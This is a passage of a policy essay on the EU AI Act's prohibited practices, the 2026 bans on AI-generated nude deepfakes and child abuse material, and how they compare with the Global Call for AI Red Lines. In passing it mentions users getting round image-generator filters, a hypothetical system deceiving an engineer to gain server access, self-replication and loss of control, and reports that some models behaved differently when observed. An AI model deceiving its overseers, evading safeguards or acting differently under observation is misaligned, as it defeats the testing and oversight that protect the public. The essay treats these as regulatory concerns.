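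Another example is a general image generator that people mostly use for illustrations and product photographs. Its maker did not intend it for sexual deepfakes, but some users will foreseeably try to make them. The maker may sell the generator in the EU if it blocks such requests, checks the output and acts on complaints. One user getting past the filters does not make the whole product illegal, but the maker has to respond. If the same trick keeps working for anyone who tries it, it becomes hard to argue that the safeguards are adequate.

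If the same product lacked most of those safeguards and repeatedly produced prohibited images of real people on request, its maker would break the ban by placing it on the market. A regulator would not have to show that the maker wanted this, and the ban would apply even if most customers only made landscapes. Grok as it worked in January 2026 looks like a possible example, although the ban did not apply then. Whether a general-purpose product is legal therefore depends on its design as well as its purpose.

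An advertising agency that buys the poorly protected generator and uses it for pictures of shoes breaches neither ban. According to recital 12, lawful use stays lawful even where the provider should have installed better safeguards, and generating prohibited material by accident is not a breach. The agency does break the ban if it makes a fake nude of a politician for a client, whether it uses this generator or gets round the filters of the well-protected version.

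The ban does not cover a schoolboy who uses an app at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph, because private users do not count as deployers. It does cover the company behind the app. Private users have to be dealt with under criminal law, which the amending regulation allows. The regulation also preserves victims' national remedies for violations of privacy, dignity or the right to their own image.

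### How good do the safeguards have to be?

Article 5 does not define "reasonable", "adequate" or "reliably", though whether a company faces the Act's highest fines can depend on all three. Recital 12 partly clarifies these terms and lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering output, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

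The recital's word "sufficiently" still doesn't give companies a failure rate to test against. The recital is also looser than the article, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, so a provider that only reduces the risk is relying on a court to read the article generously. Following the industry's best practice may not be enough either. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for sexual images of real people, but that users can get around the blocks.

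In recital 14, the legislators defend the bans as proportionate limits on free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, partly because the bans require only reasonable and adequate measures from general-purpose providers. A fixed technical standard would also become outdated quickly. These are fair reasons for a flexible test, but they don't help a small company decide whether its filter passes.

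Openly released models are the hardest case, since the developer cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's computer. According to Köver, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warns that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large corporations. Recital 12 partly addresses this concern by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. Köver writes that anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards becomes responsible for the modified version.

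On 2 December 2026, the day the two bans began to apply, the Commission published draft guidelines clarifying how they apply (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). The draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027. It came too late to help companies meet the deadline, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

Clearer safeguards alone will not reach the sites where much of the harm happens. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked images and similar material. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. The count of 50 includes search results whose content may have disappeared or never existed. Manipulated images of eight members, all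 women, were still online. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification app beside a politician's portrait or biography.

The ban on providers does not clearly apply to a gateway site that supplies no AI system of its own. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the rules to such sites and to the misuse of openly released models, and to give app stores, payment firms and web hosts their own duties. The Commission has started with the services people use to find nudification apps. On 2 December it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services.

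## Whether the bans are red lines in the sense campaigners propose

Article 5 applies only in the EU, whereas the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, seeks prohibitions that every government accepts. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 public figures and 90 organisations have signed, including Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, and ALLAI, whose founders sat on the 2019 expert group.

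The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers say a red line must hold "under any circumstances" and states must agree on it internationally. They offer ten examples but endorse no particular list, leaving that choice to scientists and diplomats.

Governments had reached no such agreement by 5 December 2026 and will almost certainly miss the deadline. The organisers had also described a more modest year-end goal, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. The closest governments have come is a statement that leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission issued in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that it asks for mandatory testing before release and suggests an international body that could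 convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. It does not open treaty talks, and the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign it.

The UN's timetable now runs past the deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Two days later, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU had both objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

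### Why behaviours need proof in advance

The organisers explain use and behaviour red lines in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Under a use red line against mass surveillance, nobody may deploy a system to track people in public, even if the system is capable of it. Under the corresponding behaviour red line, an AI agent must never track its owner's neighbours, even if the owner asks it to watch the street for burglars, and cleverly worded prompts must not be able to bypass this rule.

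The difference affects when the law must intervene. A court can order a police force to stop illegally scanning a crowd, but an order comes too late once an AI system has permanently escaped human control. The prospect of a fine may not prevent the escape either, since the developer may never have intended or expected it. The organisers therefore want developers to demonstrate "with high confidence", before deployment, that a system will not cross the line. They compare this to nuclear power, where an operator must prove that a serious failure is extremely unlikely before starting the plant.

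Such proof requires a line precise enough to test. The OECD.AI article suggests identifying what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them through case studies. This looks feasible for self-replication, because copying is an identifiable act. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, because a system that acquires more computing power to finish a user's task might be doing its job or gaining influence it should not have.

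### The Call's examples and the AI Act

The table compares the Call's six example uses and four example behaviours with Article 5 and, where Article 5 has no matching provision, with the rest of the Act.

| Example in the Call | Type | Status | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch decisions | Use | Outside scope | Excludes exclusively military systems |
| Lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Use | Outside scope | Excludes exclusively military systems |
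| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | Partly covered | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, most live identification by police, and face scraping |
| Impersonating humans | Use | Disclosure duty | Requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
| Child abuse material and manipulation of minors | Use | Partly covered | Bans systems that make the material; bans exploiting children's age only where significant harm is likely |
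| Superhuman persuasion of large populations | Use | Partly covered | Bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm, whatever the system's skill |
| Uncontrolled release of agents that can attack critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Absent | No ban; the Commission turned down a proposed ban on malware systems |
| Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Absent | No ban; a risk that makers of the most capable models must assess |
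| Self-replication or major self-improvement without human authorisation | Behaviour | Absent | No ban; likewise a risk to assess |
| Systems that humans cannot shut down after losing control | Behaviour | Absent | No ban; high-risk systems must allow human overseers to interrupt them |

None of the ten bans addresses self-replication, loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. In an unusual case, a regulator could try to use the manipulation ban in point (a), for example if a system deceived an engineer into giving it access to a server and significant harm was likely. But the breach would be the deception, so a system that copied itself without deceiving anyone would not break any of the bans.

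The shutdown duty is the Act's closest equivalent to the Call's "termination principle". It applies only to high-risk systems, and to most of those only from December 2027. It doesn't apply to a general-purpose agent outside the high-risk categories, however capable the agent is.

### The case for calling them red lines

The campaign's organisers treat the Act as a precedent, citing its tier of banned applications among the binding legal frameworks that already exist. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) likewise describes the Act as "establishing several red lines". Rotenberg later signed the Call.

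The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* goes further and calls it the first law in the world to draw such lines. "First" is debatable, because China's rules on generative AI took effect a year before the AI Act did. According to the OECD.AI article, Chinese providers must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics, which is a form of proof before deployment, though in the service of censorship. But most red lines elsewhere are voluntary or non-binding, whereas companies that violate Article 5 risk the Act's highest fines. For example, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021, but a country that ignores it faces no penalty.

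Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) separates harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, "where no safeguard is sufficient", and reserves red lines for the second kind. Several of the 2024 bans fit this criterion well. For example, a tool for guessing workers' religion from their faces would be worse if it were more accurate, and putting a human in charge of it would not help much. The EU could have added these practices to its high-risk list, with requirements on data and documentation, but it chose to prohibit them.

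### Objections and replies

The objection that the Act's bans do not apply "under any circumstances" holds against the police rule on live facial recognition, because a judge can authorise the use that the article prohibits. It holds to a lesser degree against the ban on emotion recognition, which allows the same inference for medical or safety reasons. Most of the Act's bans depend on some further condition, and within the Act's scope only the ban on untargeted face scraping comes close to being unconditional. But a condition can simply define what is forbidden, and any workable ban needs some conditions of that kind. The Call's own examples prohibit weapons without meaningful human control, impersonation without disclosure and self-replication without human authorisation.

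The harm thresholds are also a problem, because a line that a company crosses only once significant harm is likely gives little warning, especially when people disagree about what counts as harm. Defenders of the thresholds can reply that nobody has found a better test for manipulation. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed-door discussion of red lines among 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London in December 2025. The participants had trouble defining "material" manipulation and proving that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. Some suspected that the industry's demand for measurable evidence would prevent anyone from ever acting. The Call's example on persuasion also has a threshold, since it covers only systems that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and are used on large populations. A regulator might find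 that even harder to prove than harm to one user.

If a red line requires international agreement, no EU law can be one, however strict. But that definition is demanding, and the organisers do not apply it consistently, since they say that red lines on AI "already exist" and include a regional law among them. The Act also binds foreign companies that sell in the EU. Participants in the London session broadly agreed that the practical route was to harmonise rules gradually through existing coalitions and laws, without waiting for an ambitious treaty, and they liked the idea of model laws that countries could adapt. Article 5 could serve as a model law, though it would be a better one if it stopped European companies from selling the banned systems abroad.

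The timing of enforcement is a more serious difference. A provider can breach Article 5 before anyone comes to harm, but it does not have to prove anything to a regulator before selling a system. The authorities investigate later, if at all. Under the organisers' scheme, a developer who cannot prove compliance has to go "back to the drawing board".

Requiring developers to prove that their systems will not cross a given line might rule out most of today's products. The OECD.AI article says developers probably cannot prove this for many current language models, partly because they cannot trace why a model gives a particular answer. It also predicts that a full analysis would often show that the model does cross the line, since it learned by imitating people. A low average error rate is not proof either, because attackers deliberately search for the rare prompt that makes a model cross the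 line.

The organisers argue that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, whatever developers can currently achieve, and that developers may have to invent different kinds of systems. That position is coherent for a risk of extinction, but it would be a strange way to regulate a welfare agency's scoring software, because an authority can inspect the data, stop the scheme and repay the claimants. Punishment after the fact is reasonable for most of what Article 5 prohibits, though it would be a poor way to deal with self-replication, which Article 5 does not cover.

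This omission is the strongest objection. The organisers say red lines are mainly meant to prevent "the most severe and potentially irreversible harms", whereas Article 5 mostly protects privacy, equality and personal autonomy. The campaign reports that six concerns came up at all its workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Article 5 covers parts of the last two. Social scoring and surveillance, the best-known targets of the EU's bans, are not among the six.

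Global Partners Digital, however, argues that red lines apply existing human rights law to AI, and that manipulation and the loss of human agency are "a present reality", not a distant risk, though it does not address the AI Act in particular. The Call also lists systematic human rights violations among the dangers. So a ban on social scoring can be a red line without preventing a catastrophe. This argument defends the bans on the EU's list, but the list still has gaps. Article 5 offers no protection against engineered pandemics, for example, which someone may have signed the Call to prevent.

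### What EU law does about the most capable models

The EU deals with those dangers in the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The provider must also test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Recital 110's examples of systemic risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves. The EU's expert group had dropped similar long-term scenarios from its main text in 2019, but five years later the Act included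 them as risks for companies to manage.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept and measures the model against them. It also gives the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release but does not need the Office's approval.

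One commitment in the Code comes close to a ban on release. Signatories promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, limiting access or withholding the model. This commitment resembles the companies' own safety policies, which the Call cites as early behaviour red lines. For example, OpenAI says in its policy that it would "halt further development" of models with critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The Code gives such promises some legal weight, because the AI Office can check whether signatories keep them. However, each company decides what risk is acceptable, and one that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, can show in another way that it complies with the Act.

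Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that refuses. It can therefore in effect ban a particular model after investigating it, but no clause in the Act prohibits releasing a model because it can copy itself or explain how to make a pathogen. The chapter also mainly covers models on the market, so it may not apply to a company that uses a dangerous model only internally, whereas the Call's example on self-replication would prohibit even developing a self-replicating system.

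### Child abuse material as a use and a behaviour

The 2026 bans do not fit neatly on either side of the campaign's distinction. The OECD.AI article lists child sexual abuse material under uses, explaining that a system may be technically capable of producing it but that creating it is forbidden. EU law now also requires the maker of a general image generator to guard against this output, which its customers might request.

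The campaigners had already moved in the same direction. Under one red line discussed in London, publicly deployed advanced systems "must not be able to generate" child abuse material. This is a behaviour red line, and its wording comes from a report by one of the Call's two lead organisations. The OECD.AI article puts surveillance and impersonation on both of its lists. This suggests that uses and behaviours are two ways of writing a rule rather than two separate sets of harms. One rule is addressed to the person who misuses a system and the other to the company that designs it, and a legislature can write both for the same harm.

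The Commission had also read the original bans partly in this way. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines hold providers responsible for not selling systems "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way. In 2026 legislators wrote the provider's responsibility into Article 5 itself for two kinds of material.

The new rule resembles a behaviour red line in that it concerns a product's design and applies from the day the product goes on sale, whatever users ask for. But it is much weaker, because it requires only reasonable safeguards, whereas a behaviour red line requires that the system never produce the material, even for a skilled attacker. An occasional failure therefore does not make the product illegal under the Act. A provider can also start selling without showing anyone that its safeguards work, though it may later have to show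 an authority.

The new rule is even less of a red line by Global Partners Digital's definition than the older bans are, because a good enough safeguard makes the generator lawful. The rule fits that definition better when applied to a dedicated nudification app, since the harm is the purpose of the product.

The EU could still use the same wording for some of the dangers that Article 5 leaves out. It could prohibit selling a model that foreseeably and reproducibly gives detailed help with biological weapons, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Testers could send the model such requests and record how often it complies, much as they can with an image generator. Loss of control would be harder to cover this way, because it does not come as an answer to a request. The Future Society reports that some advanced models have already behaved differently when observed, so a system could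 pass every test and still fail in use. A developer could therefore install reasonable safeguards without establishing whether the system would stay under control, which the organisers want developers to establish before release.
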